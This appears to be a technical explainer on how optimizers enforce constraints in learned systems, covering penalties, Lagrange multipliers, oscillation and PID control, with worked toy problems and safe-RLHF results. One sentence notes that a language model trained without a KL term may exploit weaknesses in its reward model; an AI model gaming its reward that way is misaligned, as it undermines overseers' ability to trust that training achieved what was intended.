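# How the choice of optimizer changes whether learned systems honour their constraints

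## What it means for a learned system to honour a constraint

Constrained learning trains a model to do a task well while keeping some measured quantity under a stated limit. A walking robot might have to move quickly without exceeding a speed limit. A language model might have to answer questions helpfully while giving real help with at most one harmful request in ten. Developers can build the limit into training in several ways, and even with the same task, data and limit, one run can finish just inside the limit while another finishes outside it, or so far inside that the model is useless at its task.

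"Optimizer" here means the whole rule that uses an objective and its constraints to change the model or choose among candidate models. Machine learning engineers often use the word more narrowly, for the step rule (Adam is the best known) that converts a gradient into new parameter values. The step rule is only one part of what determines whether a system satisfies its constraints.

### The constrained problem

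In symbols, the problem is to minimize f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ ε. The variable x stands for whatever training can change, usually the model's parameters. The objective f falls as the model gets better at its task, the cost g is the restricted quantity, and the constraint level ε is its maximum allowed value. A solution is feasible if it meets every constraint and infeasible otherwise. Solutions whose cost equals ε make up the constraint boundary. The answer to the problem is the feasible x with the lowest f, even if some infeasible x has a lower one.

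That rule makes the limit a requirement, whereas a preference can be outweighed by enough improvement elsewhere. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives the example of a model for a phone or other small device, which does not ship if it exceeds its memory limit, however accurate it is. The paper also points to a difference in accountability. Anyone can check whether a trained model meets a constraint level, so moving that level from 1% to 2% is a visible concession. Lowering a penalty weight from 3 to 2 may concede just as much, but it passes for routine tuning.

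They do not want every quantity turned into a constraint. A hard limit is too sharp a cutoff for a mild preference, or for a proxy with no meaningful threshold. Their accountability argument concerns how people state the problem; whether a given optimizer then meets the stated level is a separate empirical question.

Constraints also differ in how much cost they allow. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) separate soft constraints, such as limits on a robot's battery use, from hard ones, such as avoiding collisions with people, where any cost is catastrophic. Safety research customarily sets a positive cost limit, which is 25 units per episode in Safety Gymnasium, a widely used suite of simulated robot tasks. They object that this treats some failure as acceptable when none may be, and they set the limit for hard constraints at zero.

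### Constrained Markov decision processes

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a score, and adjusts so that it scores higher next time. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward for each step. A policy, written π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c for each step and a constraint level d. The problem becomes

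maximize J_r(π) = E[Σ r(s_t, a_t)] subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d,

where s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, the sums run over one episode (one complete attempt at the task), and E is the average over the episodes that the policy produces. Many versions also shrink the weight of later steps by a discount factor. This is the general problem again, with f equal to minus the expected reward, g to the expected cost and ε to d.

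*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, includes one called Humanoid Velocity. A two-legged figure earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost on every time step when its speed exceeds a threshold, which is 1.41 metres per second at the easiest level. The speed threshold determines which steps incur a cost, while the constraint limits the total cost over the whole episode to 25. If each speeding step incurs one unit of cost, a policy that speeds on 20 steps of every episode is feasible because its total stays below 25.

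A language model fits the same framework if we treat the prompt as the state and the whole answer as a single action. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) trained a model to answer requests that combine an image and text, under two constraints. The average probability of substantive help with a harmful request had to stay at or below 0.10, and so did the average probability of refusing a benign one. Including the second constraint makes sense because a model could satisfy the first by refusing every request.

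### The basic training methods

Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model on example answers by raising the probability it assigns to each successive word in them. Reinforcement learning can work without example answers if something can score the model's own answers.

Policy gradient methods sample behaviour from the current policy, score it, and shift the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more probable. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that sampling is enough because the gradient of the expected reward equals the average of R(τ) ∇ log p(τ), where τ is one sampled run of behaviour, R(τ) is its reward and p(τ) is its probability under the policy. The environment's transition probabilities drop out of the formula because they do not depend on the parameters.

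Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a policy gradient method that limits the size of each update, typically by clipping the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now common for language models, samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward and usually dividing by the group's standard deviation. GRPO therefore doesn't need the second network that PPO uses to estimate how good an average answer would be.

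Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average, under the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, and it is zero when the two are identical. Training on human feedback commonly subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the model near a reference version of itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that without this term the model may drift away from the reference and exploit weaknesses in the reward model, the learned scorer that stands in for human judgement. When the multiple is fixed, the KL term is a preference in the sense above, because it discourages distance without forbidding any particular amount.

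### Four questions about compliance

The claim that a trained system satisfies its constraint can mean several things, and an optimizer that does well under one meaning may do badly under another.

A learned system may meet a constraint throughout training or only by the end of it. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many algorithms for constrained decision processes ensure safety only once they have converged, and may violate the limit before then. Their method keeps expected cost under the limit in every episode with high probability, but the guarantee requires prior knowledge, including at least one starting policy that is safe under every plausible model of the environment.

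Tomilin and colleagues measured how far four methods exceeded the cost limit during training by averaging the excess over the whole run. On Humanoid Velocity, all four finished within the limit, but three had exceeded it earlier in training, one of them by an average of more than the limit itself. The fourth stayed within the limit throughout but barely learned the task. How much these violations matter depends on where the system learns. Wagner and colleagues set them aside because they assume training happens in a simulator, which isn't true of a robot that learns in a real warehouse.

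A constraint can apply on average or in each case. The formula above is an expected constraint, which limits the average cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares it with stricter alternatives. A chance constraint limits the fraction of cases that exceed a threshold, for instance the share of episodes that ever enter an unsafe state. An almost-sure constraint requires the total cost to stay within the limit with probability one, and the strictest versions apply that requirement at every step. Expected constraints are popular partly because costs add up just as rewards do, so the same methods handle both.

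The probability that an episode contains any unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps per episode. Keeping that expected number at or below 0.01 therefore guarantees that no more than 1% of episodes contain a violation. A limit of 25 gives no such guarantee, because a probability can never exceed one, and an average within the limit can include some very bad episodes. With a limit of zero, constraining the average is the same as forbidding violations in every episode, because costs are never negative. Wagner and colleagues use this fact to turn their hard requirement into an ordinary constraint on expected cost.

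Whether a system honours a constraint also depends on the data used to check it. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a model can meet its constraint on the training examples and violate it on new ones, though they add that penalties offer no better protection. In Han's experiments with a well-calibrated scorer, harm limits of 20%, 10% and 5% led to harm rates of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5% on held-out adversarial prompts, so only the 5% limit failed to hold. These figures are hard to attribute to generalization error alone, because the held-out prompts came from a broader set of tests and Han had selected the harmful training prompts for difficulty.

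Finally, a constraint can hold as measured but not as intended, or the reverse. One of Han's scorers gave an average refusal probability of 0.18 on benign requests, where an independent judge found a rate of 0.02. The limit was 0.10, so the measured cost violated the constraint while the real cost satisfied it. An error in the opposite direction would be worse, because it would certify a system that breaks its limit. Even an accurately measured cost can fail to capture what a constraint is for. In one CRAX task, an agent pushes a block past hazards towards a goal, and only the agent's own contact with a hazard counts as cost, so the block can pass through hazards freely. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but if the purpose were to keep everything out of the hazard zone, the cost would leave out the block's contacts.

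### A toy problem with a known answer

Real training runs mix all four questions, so it helps to have a problem small enough to solve by hand. Ramirez and colleagues use one adapted from Degrave and Korshunova: minimize cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.5, with x between 0 and π/2.

On that interval, cos x falls and sin x rises as x increases, so lowering the objective always raises the cost. Without the constraint, the best choice is x = π/2, where the objective is 0 and the cost is 1, twice the limit. The constraint restricts x to values from 0 to π/6. The objective falls across that range, so the best feasible point is x = π/6, or about 0.524, where the cost is exactly 0.5 and the objective is about 0.866.

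The solution comes with a second number, the Lagrange multiplier λ, which weights the excess cost when it is added to the objective to give cos x + λ(sin x − 0.5). The slope of this sum, −sin x + λ cos x, must be zero at the solution x = π/6, so λ = tan(π/6) ≈ 0.577. At that weight, the objective's pull towards larger x exactly cancels the constraint's pull towards smaller x.

The multiplier is also the price of tightening the limit. Lower the limit slightly, from 0.50 to 0.49, and the best achievable objective gets worse by about 0.577 × 0.01, or 0.0058. (The exact figure is 0.0057; the multiplier is a rate at a point, so it is only approximate over a distance.) The same calculation at neighbouring limits gives:

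| Limit on sin x | Best x | Objective cos x | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.412 | 0.917 | 0.436 |
| 0.5 | 0.524 | 0.866 | 0.577 |
| 0.6 | 0.644 | 0.800 | 0.750 |

In the last column, each further tightening of the limit loses less reward than the one before, though it would usually lose more. Tomilin and colleagues found the usual pattern when they trained a version of PPO with Lagrange multipliers at limits of 15, 25 and 35: tightening the limit by ten lost much more reward than loosening it by ten gained. The toy problem curves the other way, which is enough to make every fixed penalty weight fail. Because the problem is deliberately awkward, a failure on it shows that a method can fail, but not how often. The problem also has no noise, no new data and no gap between what is measured and what is intended.

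The toy problem's solution sits on the constraint boundary, the only place where an optimizer has to give up some performance but should give up no more than necessary. If the limit were 1.2, the unconstrained answer π/2 would already be feasible, the multiplier would be zero, and the constraint would not affect the answer. The same happens in some benchmark tasks. At the easiest level of two CRAX tasks, even plain PPO, which ignores cost, finished within the limit, so comparing methods there shows differences in reward but not in how they handle a constraint. Solutions far inside the limit are not much more informative. At x = 0 the toy cost is zero and the objective is at its worst, the equivalent of a robot that stands still.

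Five families of optimizer handle the trade-off between task performance and compliance in different ways. A fixed penalty adds the constrained quantity to the objective with a weight chosen before training. Lagrange multiplier methods adjust that weight during training, raising it while the quantity is over the limit and lowering it while the quantity is under. Projection replaces a proposed update or solution that would break the limit with the nearest one that satisfies the limit or a local approximation of it. A lexicographic objective puts the goals in strict order, so task performance counts only among solutions that tie on safety. Rank-based population search keeps many candidate models, sorts them by some mix of compliance and performance, and builds the next generation from those at the top.

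## Fixed penalties

With a fixed penalty, the problem of minimizing f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ ε becomes

minimize f(x) + c·g(x).

The letter c now stands for the penalty weight, not the cost of a single step. Any code that minimizes a single loss can minimize this one with nearly the same computation per step, which helps explain why the method is so common. But the constraint level ε no longer appears in the formula. The weight sets how much performance to trade for a given reduction in cost, and the cost at the end of training is whatever results from that trade-off.

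### No weight solves the toy problem

For the toy problem, the weighted sum is cos x + c sin x, where c is the weight and x is between 0 and π/2. The right answer is π/6, and Ramirez and colleagues prove that no weight produces it. The second derivative of the sum, −cos x − c sin x, is negative throughout the interval, so the graph is an arch whose lowest point is at one of its ends. The sum equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2, so the two ends tie when the weight is exactly 1. Any weight below 1 gives π/2, which violates the limit, and any weight above 1 gives 0, which is far too cautious.

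Setting c to the Lagrange multiplier, 0.577, doesn't help. The sum is then flat at π/6, as it should be, but that point is its maximum. The sum is 1.155 there, compared with 1 at x = 0 and 0.577 at x = π/2.

### Why weighted sums miss some solutions

Every achievable model can be plotted as a point, with its cost on the horizontal axis and its objective on the vertical one. The lower edge of this cloud of points is the trade-off curve, which gives the best objective available at each cost. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line of slope −c, so minimizing the sum means sliding that line down until it is about to leave the cloud. The last point it touches always lies on the convex envelope, which has the shape of a string pulled tight against the underside of the cloud. Wherever the trade-off curve bulges upward, the string cuts straight across, and no choice of slope reaches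 the solutions in between.

The toy problem's trade-off curve is a quarter circle that bulges along its whole length, so a weighted sum can reach only its two ends. A real problem's curve might have a short bulge or none, in which case a weighted sum fails only if the limit falls inside a bulge. But Ramirez and colleagues point out that checking for a bulge near the limit requires knowing the curve there, which means having already solved the constrained problem.

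If f and g are both convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below it, the right weight exists and is the Lagrange multiplier. The weighted sum is then convex too, so any point where it is flat is a global minimum. For example, minimizing (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1 gives x = 1 with a multiplier of 2, and the sum (x − 2)² + 2x also has its minimum at x = 1. A weight of 1 would give x = 1.5, which breaks the limit, and a weight of 3 would give x = 0.5, which is further below the limit than necessary. Even in this convex example, only one weight puts the minimum at the limit, and developers rarely know that weight in advance. Deep learning problems are rarely convex.

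### Penalties on the excess alone

Classical optimization uses a different kind of penalty, max(0, g(x) − ε), which applies only to the violation and puts the constraint level ε back into the formula. *Penalty and Barrier Methods for Constrained Optimization* (Freund, 2004) defines a penalty function as zero at every feasible point and positive everywhere else. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt such methods from their criticism, which is easy to overlook because people call both kinds "penalties".

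The most common version squares the excess. A squared penalty is almost flat just past the limit, so a small violation adds almost no penalty while the objective still improves at its full rate. The minimum is where the penalty grows as fast as the objective improves, at an excess of roughly λ/(2c), where λ is the Lagrange multiplier and c is the penalty weight. A larger weight shrinks the excess, but in general no finite weight removes it completely. On the toy problem, a weight of 10 leaves an excess of 0.031 and a weight of 100 leaves 0.003.

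The textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* describes solving a series of problems with growing penalty weights, starting each from the previous solution. Large weights make the later problems harder because the function curves steeply across the constraint boundary but only gently along it, and many standard methods perform poorly on functions like this. The series converges to the true solution if each stage finds a global minimum. Otherwise, it can stall at an infeasible point where no small step reduces the violation.

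Leaving out the square gives an exact penalty, c·max(0, g(x) − ε), which can produce the constrained solution at a finite weight. Its slope jumps at the boundary instead of growing from zero, so if the weight is large enough, even a tiny step outside raises the penalty by more than it lowers the objective. Freund proves that for convex problems, under a standard regularity condition, any weight above the largest multiplier gives exactly the solutions of the constrained problem.

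Without convexity, the chapter's theorem guarantees only that the right answer is a local minimum. In the toy problem, with a weight of 1, well above the multiplier of 0.577, π/6 is a local minimum with a total of 0.866, but the total at π/2 is lower, at 0.5. The weight must exceed √3 (about 1.73), three times the multiplier, before π/6 becomes the global minimum.

A log barrier keeps solutions strictly feasible by adding the term −c·ln(ε − g(x)), which grows without bound as the constrained quantity g(x) approaches the limit ε from below. Reducing the weight c moves the solutions closer to the limit. Training must start from a feasible point, because the barrier is undefined for a model that violates the constraint, such as a language model that initially helps with too many harmful requests.

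These are the global minima for the toy problem, where the limit on sin x is 0.5:

| Term added to cos x | Weight c | Resulting sin x |
|---|---|---|
| c·sin x | below 1 | 1 |
| c·sin x | above 1 | 0 |
| c·max(0, sin x − 0.5)² | 10 | 0.531 |
| c·max(0, sin x − 0.5)² | 100 | 0.503 |
| c·max(0, sin x − 0.5) | above 1.73 | 0.500 |
| −c·ln(0.5 − sin x) | 0.01 | 0.482 |

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, added an exact penalty to PPO. In their theory, the penalty weight must be at least as large as the largest multiplier, which nobody knows beforehand. But the algorithm estimates the new policy's cost from situations that the old policy visited, and the worst-case error from this approximation grows in proportion to the weight. They rescaled the reward and cost estimates to a common range, after which one fixed weight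 gave generally good results across their tasks. *CSPO* (2026) adds that large weights can make gradients noisier and policies overly cautious.

Some penalties also reward keeping a margin inside the limit. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that if this reward keeps growing at a constant rate, it may outweigh the task reward, leaving the agent deep in the safe region without reaching its goal. The paper proposes a penalty that equals the excess z when z is positive and α(eᶻ − 1) when z is negative, so the reward for extra caution levels off at α. With a weighted sum, each further unit of cost removed adds the same reward.

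This last difference disappears when the limit is zero. Costs are never negative, so the excess is the cost itself, and the weighted sum is an exact penalty. In the toy problem, a limit of zero makes x = 0 the right answer, and any weight above 1 gives that answer. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves a related result for reinforcement learning that also rewards randomness in the policy. For any tolerance, however small, some finite penalty makes the optimal policy safe to within that tolerance. So the case against weighted sums is weakest for the strictest constraints, provided that the weight is large enough and training finds the optimum.

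### What it costs to find a weight

In the first of two small experiments on tuning, Ramirez and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 400 points, split evenly between two classes, and required its average predicted probability of class 0 to be at least 70%. They chose this requirement to conflict with the data, since an accurate classifier would average about 50%. They tried 20 penalty weights between 0 and 100, and none gave an average of 70%. The 14 smallest, up to a weight of 1, gave averages between 50% and 54%. The next weight, 2.15, gave 75% with an accuracy of 74%, and larger weights pushed the average towards 100% while accuracy fell to about 50%. When they used Lagrange multipliers instead, 15 of 20 step sizes from the same grid hit the target, with 84% accuracy.

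A fixed weight of about 1.83 would probably have worked too, so this doesn't show that no suitable weight existed. The successful multiplier runs settled at about that weight, which lies in the gap between 1 and 2.15, and their updates to the model were then the same as those of a fixed penalty of 1.83. The paper notes in a footnote that a finer sweep might have found a usable weight. The experiment is evidence that usable weights can occupy a narrow range that developers have to search for, which is a weaker claim than the toy problem supports.

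The second experiment measured how long such a search takes. The task was to train a network to recognize handwritten digits with at most 50% of its connection weights active. The researchers started with penalty weights of 0.001 and 1, which left 84.5% and 25.3% active, and then repeatedly halved the interval on a logarithmic scale. Five more runs gave 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and finally 50.5%, which was within their tolerance of one percentage point.

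Seven runs for one usable model is a lot of computation when each run is large. However, the second run already satisfied the constraint, and the remaining five only brought the model closer to the limit. The accepted model is, strictly speaking, slightly over it. The paper says that excess sparsity hurt the 25.3% model's performance, but its training accuracy was 99.97%, compared with 99.99% for the final model, so overshooting made almost no measured difference on this task.

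A penalty weight that works for one model may also fail for the next, because its effect depends on the units and scale of both the objective and the cost. With several constraints, developers have to choose all the weights together. By contrast, a limit such as "at most 50% active" keeps its meaning when the architecture changes.

### Relaxing a requirement without stating it

The accountability argument of Ramirez and colleagues would hold even if tuning required no effort or compute. Suppose a classifier should treat two groups equally, with a gap of zero. A developer lowers the penalty weight, accuracy rises, a small gap opens, and the team reports the accuracy. Nobody decided that a small gap was acceptable. Anyone can measure the gap afterwards, but the training problem includes no stated level to compare it with.

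The argument is strongest when the requirement is written down only in the loss function. A company could train with a fixed weight and still publish a limit that every model must meet before release, so that lowering the weight could not hide a violation. In the digit experiment, for example, the penalty contained no limit, but the researchers kept 50% as their target and rejected models that missed it. They applied the target by hand between runs, whereas a constrained method applies it during training.

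### Where fixed penalties hold up

Ramirez and colleagues accept fixed penalties for mild preferences and for proxies without a meaningful threshold. They also accept that a moderately tuned penalty is often an adequate baseline, that its simplicity saves engineering work, and that constrained methods can oscillate or diverge. But they object to choosing a penalty for convenience when a requirement is non-negotiable.

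An older experiment produced results more favourable to penalties. In *Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks*, Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua (2017) trained a network to estimate the positions of 17 body joints from a photograph, under constraints such as equal lengths for the left and right forearms. A penalty trained with Adam gave the best results, although they had expected hard constraints to do better. The hard-constraint methods were on average 10 to 100 times slower and did not satisfy the constraints even on the training data. Enforcing all the constraints at once was too computationally demanding, so each update handled a small subset and could undo the progress made on the others.

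That result supports classical penalties more than weighted sums, because the penalty was the squared violation of each constraint. It also covers only one way of enforcing constraints, which required solving a large linear system at every step. The multiplier methods that Ramirez and colleagues recommend need less computation and don't involve solving such a system.

### A fixed penalty for language models

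The most direct defence of fixed penalties for language models comes from Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. They start from Safe RLHF, an earlier method in which one learned model scores helpfulness, another scores harm, and a Lagrange multiplier sets the weight on harm. They replace the harm scorer with a classifier trained on answers labelled safe or unsafe, and the multiplier with a fixed exact penalty. The new objective is to maximize

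J_R − λ·max(0, J_C − d),

where J_R is the average helpfulness reward, J_C the average harm score, d the limit and λ now a constant, which they set to 20.

Their theorem applies when no reward exceeds R_max in absolute value. For any tolerance t, if λ is at least R_max/t, a policy that maximizes this objective has an average cost of at most d + t and a reward at least as high as that of the best policy that obeys the limit exactly. The proof of the cost bound is by contradiction. If the cost exceeded the limit by more than t, the penalty would be more than λt, which is at least R_max, so the policy's total score would be negative. The best compliant policy incurs no penalty, so its score is just its reward, which is assumed to be zero or more, and it would therefore score higher than the supposed optimum.

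That last step is valid only if rewards are never negative, which is not one of the theorem's assumptions. Suppose R_max is 1, every compliant policy earns −1, and some other policy earns +1 while exceeding the limit by 1.5t. With λ = 1/t, the second policy scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is higher than the compliant policies' −1, although its violation is larger than t. Doubling the required weight restores the guarantee, because rewards between −R_max and R_max differ by at most 2R_max.

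The size of the weight is a bigger problem. With λ = 20 and the corrected bound, a tolerance of 0.1 requires rewards no larger than 1 in absolute value, but the listed training settings clip scores at 50. If rewards can get that large, the theorem only guarantees that the average cost exceeds the limit by at most 5, which rules nothing out because the cost is a probability and can't exceed 1. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm doesn't use R_max and that they chose a moderate weight by experiment. The certificate in the title therefore gives no useful guarantee for the model they trained.

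The theorem also assumes a global optimum, which training a neural network does not guarantee, and it omits the KL term and supervised loss used in the training run. It limits only the average of the classifier's scores. Human reviewers checked 898 of the trained model's answers that the classifier had labelled safe and judged 56 of them unsafe.

The experiments on the penalty weight look much like ordinary penalty tuning. When the weight varied between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around a model's safeguards) remained unsafe. At a fixed weight of 30, every answer fell in the safe region, but helpfulness dropped considerably. Exact-penalty theory predicts no such drop, because once the weight is above the threshold, increasing it does not move the optimum. One possible cause is that training applies the penalty based on the average cost of a small batch.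 When the true average is right at the limit, many batches exceed it by chance, and each one pushes the model towards caution in proportion to the weight.

The empirical case is better than the theoretical one. Pandit and colleagues trained all four combinations of harm scorer and weighting method, and people judged the answers, both on the team's own prompts and on JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 jailbreak prompts:

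| Harm scorer | Weight on harm | Safe answers, own prompts | Safe answers, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Multiplier | 64.0% | 57.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| New classifier | Multiplier | 75.3% | 71.0% |
| New classifier | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 91.5% |

The fixed penalty produced safer answers than the multiplier with either scorer. Refusals alone don't explain the gain, since the share of JailbreakBench answers that were both safe and helpful also rose, from 64.5% to 85.5% with the new classifier. But a heavier weight on harm would make answers safer under almost any method, and these percentages don't show how close each run came to its own limit. They are good evidence that this penalty, at this weight, produced a safer model than this multiplier did, but it is harder to tell whether it handled the constraint better.

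The same formula has a firmer guarantee when it selects answers instead of training a model. Pandit and colleagues also sampled ten answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward minus penalty. Finding the best of ten is trivial, so the assumption of a global optimum holds. The bound then applies to each chosen answer if at least one candidate meets the limit, the penalty weight is large enough and the harm scorer is accurate. On 80 prompts, a human expert judged 76 of the selected answers safe, compared with 49 when the candidates came from the Safe RLHF model.

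## Lagrange multipliers and why they oscillate

A Lagrange multiplier method adjusts the weight λ in this sum during training:

L(x, λ) = f(x) + λ(g(x) − ε).

Training alternates between two updates. The primal update moves the model's parameters a small step in the direction that lowers L:

x ← x − η(∇f(x) + λ∇g(x)).

The dual update moves the multiplier λ a small step in the direction that raises L. Since L rises with λ at the rate g(x) − ε, the step is

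λ ← max(0, λ + α(g(x) − ε)).

The step sizes are η and α, and the max keeps the multiplier from going negative, because a negative multiplier would reward the model for extra cost. The multiplier stays constant only if the cost equals the limit, or if the multiplier is zero and the cost is below the limit. A run that settles has therefore met its constraint, which a fixed penalty doesn't guarantee, but many runs don't settle.

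### One turn of the cycle

Suppose a robot's cost limit is 25 per episode, α is 0.035, and training starts with a cost of 60 and a multiplier near zero. At that cost, each dual update adds 0.035 × 35, or about 1.2, to the multiplier. At first the multiplier is too small for the penalty to outweigh the reward, so the cost stays high and the multiplier keeps growing. Once the penalty is large enough, the cost starts to fall.

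When the cost falls back to 25, the multiplier is at its peak, because every update so far has added to it. The penalty keeps pushing the cost down, perhaps to 10, and the robot gives up more reward than the limit requires. Each dual update now subtracts about 0.5 from the multiplier, and it takes many updates before the reward outweighs the penalty again. The multiplier reaches its lowest point just as the cost climbs back through 25, and the cycle repeats.

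The multiplier is always a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recorded this pattern in a simulated four-legged robot that had to press buttons, and recognized it as typical of a badly tuned integral controller. An integral controller sets its output from the accumulated error. Leaving aside the cutoff at zero, repeated dual updates do the same thing:

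λ_T = λ_0 + α Σ (g(x_t) − ε),

where the sum runs over the T updates so far. An old violation counts as much as a new one, and the sum contains nothing about whether the cost is currently rising or falling.

### Why the toy problem spirals outward

Whether the swings die out depends on the curvature of L. Stooke and colleagues build on an analysis from 1988 by Platt and Barr, who treated training as continuous motion and combined the two updates into one equation:

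ẍ + Aẋ + α(g(x) − ε)∇g(x) = 0, with A = ∇²f(x) + λ∇²g(x).

The dots denote rates of change over training time, and ∇² denotes second derivatives. A weight on a spring obeys the same kind of equation. The last term pulls the model back towards the constraint boundary, and A acts as friction. If A is positive (positive definite, when there are many parameters), the oscillations shrink and the run converges. Convex problems tend to have this friction, but neural networks aren't guaranteed to.

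The toy problem, minimizing cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.5, has negative friction. At its solution, x = π/6 and λ = 0.577, so A = −cos x − λ sin x = −1.155. Write u for the parameter's small deviation from the solution and v for the multiplier's. With α = 1, the two updates become

u̇ = 1.155u − 0.866v
v̇ = 0.866u.

The number 0.866 is the slope of sin x at π/6. A parameter that is too large raises the multiplier, and a multiplier that is too large lowers the parameter, so the two coupling terms produce rotation. The 1.155 term amplifies any deviation in the parameter. The system's eigenvalues are 0.577 ± 0.645i, and their positive real part means the iterates spiral outward. According to these equations, a deviation would grow 276-fold in one full turn.

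Slowing the multiplier down doesn't help here. The eigenvalues add up to 1.155 whatever α is, so at least one always has a positive real part. Stooke and colleagues note that convergence proofs for constrained reinforcement learning have relied on a slow multiplier, which gives the policy time to adapt to each new weight. In the toy problem, no weight makes π/6 the best answer, so adapting fully means jumping to one end of the interval.

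The linear equations hold only near the solution, and the actual run never completes an oscillation. If it starts at x = 0.6 with the correct multiplier, x and the multiplier both rise until x reaches π/2, when the multiplier is about 1.5. The slope of sin x is zero there, so the penalty's gradient is zero however large the multiplier is. As a result, sin x stays at twice its limit while the multiplier grows forever.

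### Adding friction

The augmented Lagrangian adds a squared term to L:

f(x) + λ(g(x) − ε) + (ρ/2)(g(x) − ε)².

(For an inequality constraint the square needs a cutoff, so that it doesn't penalize a model with room to spare. The cutoff makes no difference near a solution with a positive multiplier.) The squared term has curvature ρ × 0.866², or 0.75ρ, at the toy solution. The parameter's own term becomes 1.155 − 0.75ρ, which is negative once ρ exceeds about 1.54:

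| Weight ρ | Deviation after one full turn |
|---|---|
| 0 | 276 times as large |
| 1 | 4.5 times as large |
| 1.54 | unchanged |
| 2 | 0.28 times as large |
| above 3.85 | no turns; it shrinks without oscillating |

These thresholds apply to continuous time. If both updates take simultaneous steps of size η, ρ must exceed 1.54 + η, and a very large ρ needs small steps to avoid overshooting.

Unlike a squared penalty on its own, this sum leaves no violation at the solution, because the multiplier term balances the objective's gradient there. A moderate ρ is therefore enough, but only locally. At the correct multiplier, the global minimum of the augmented Lagrangian is still at π/2 unless ρ exceeds about 4.62.

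Stooke and colleagues added friction through the multiplier instead. Their PID controller, named for its proportional, integral and derivative terms, sets

λ = max(0, K_P e + K_I I + K_D D),

where e is the current excess over the limit, I is the accumulated excess and D is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The proportional term responds to a violation immediately and disappears as soon as the violation does. The derivative term can raise the penalty while the cost is still inside the limit but climbing, although Stooke and colleagues caution that it may be prone to instability.

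In the toy problem, K_P has exactly the same effect as ρ. The gradient of the squared term is ρ(g(x) − ε)∇g(x), the same push that the model would get from adding ρ times the excess to the multiplier. The equations of Stooke and colleagues still contain the extra curvature term that the squared penalty introduces, because their λ already includes the proportional part, although they thought their version avoided it. In *SPPID*, Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues (2026) prove in general that integral action enforces the constraint and proportional action produces the augmented Lagrangian. Derivative action changes the directions in which the model's parameters move, and as its weight grows without limit, the method becomes a form of projection. They prove this last result only for equality constraints and use no derivative term for inequalities.

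Inequality constraints have a problem of their own called integrator windup. Suppose the cost is 10 below the limit for 100 updates. Without a cutoff at zero, an α of 0.035 would take the multiplier down by 35, and the cost would then have to be 10 above the limit for another 100 updates to bring it back. Centorrino and colleagues prevent this with

μ = max(0, ξ + k_p g(x)), ξ̇ = k_i(μ − ξ),

where g(x) is now the excess over the limit, μ is the multiplier that the model sees and ξ is the stored total. Whenever the cutoff sets μ to zero, ξ decays towards zero as well. The simpler cutoff in the standard dual update also stops downward windup, but neither one prevents a long early violation from building up too large a multiplier.

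Momentum, the usual way to speed up gradient descent, carries part of each step into the next, but it does not cure the oscillation. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) explain why in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, and report that their own proportional-integral update reliably stabilized the multiplier.

### How well PID control works in practice

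Stooke and colleagues reported large reductions in violations, but later comparisons were less favourable. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO on four simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. They first ran it ten times at each of many fixed weights to find the weight at which the cost crossed the limit. That weight varied between tasks, and the return fell as the weight rose further.

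They then let the plain dual update choose the weight. It matched the reward of the best fixed weight on two of the tasks and beat it on the other two. If only the final weight mattered, the best fixed weight should have done at least as well. Spoor and colleagues attribute the gain to the very different paths the two kinds of run take through training. One plausible mechanism is that a low starting multiplier lets the agent learn the task before the penalty becomes heavy. The result conflicts with the language model experiments of Pandit and colleagues, in which a fixed penalty worked better.

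The plain update also oscillated. PID control could reduce the oscillation, but it requires tuning three weights instead of the multiplier's step size. It was highly sensitive to those weights and did not consistently beat the plain update on stability or reward. Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID control moves the stability problem elsewhere without solving it.

*Saute RL* (2022) reports similar results after what it calls significant tuning efforts. In a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, the average safety cost during training was 13.7 with PID control and 16.7 with the plain update. The 99th percentile was worse with PID control, at 83 against 64. None of the multiplier methods converged in another environment, a simulated arm.

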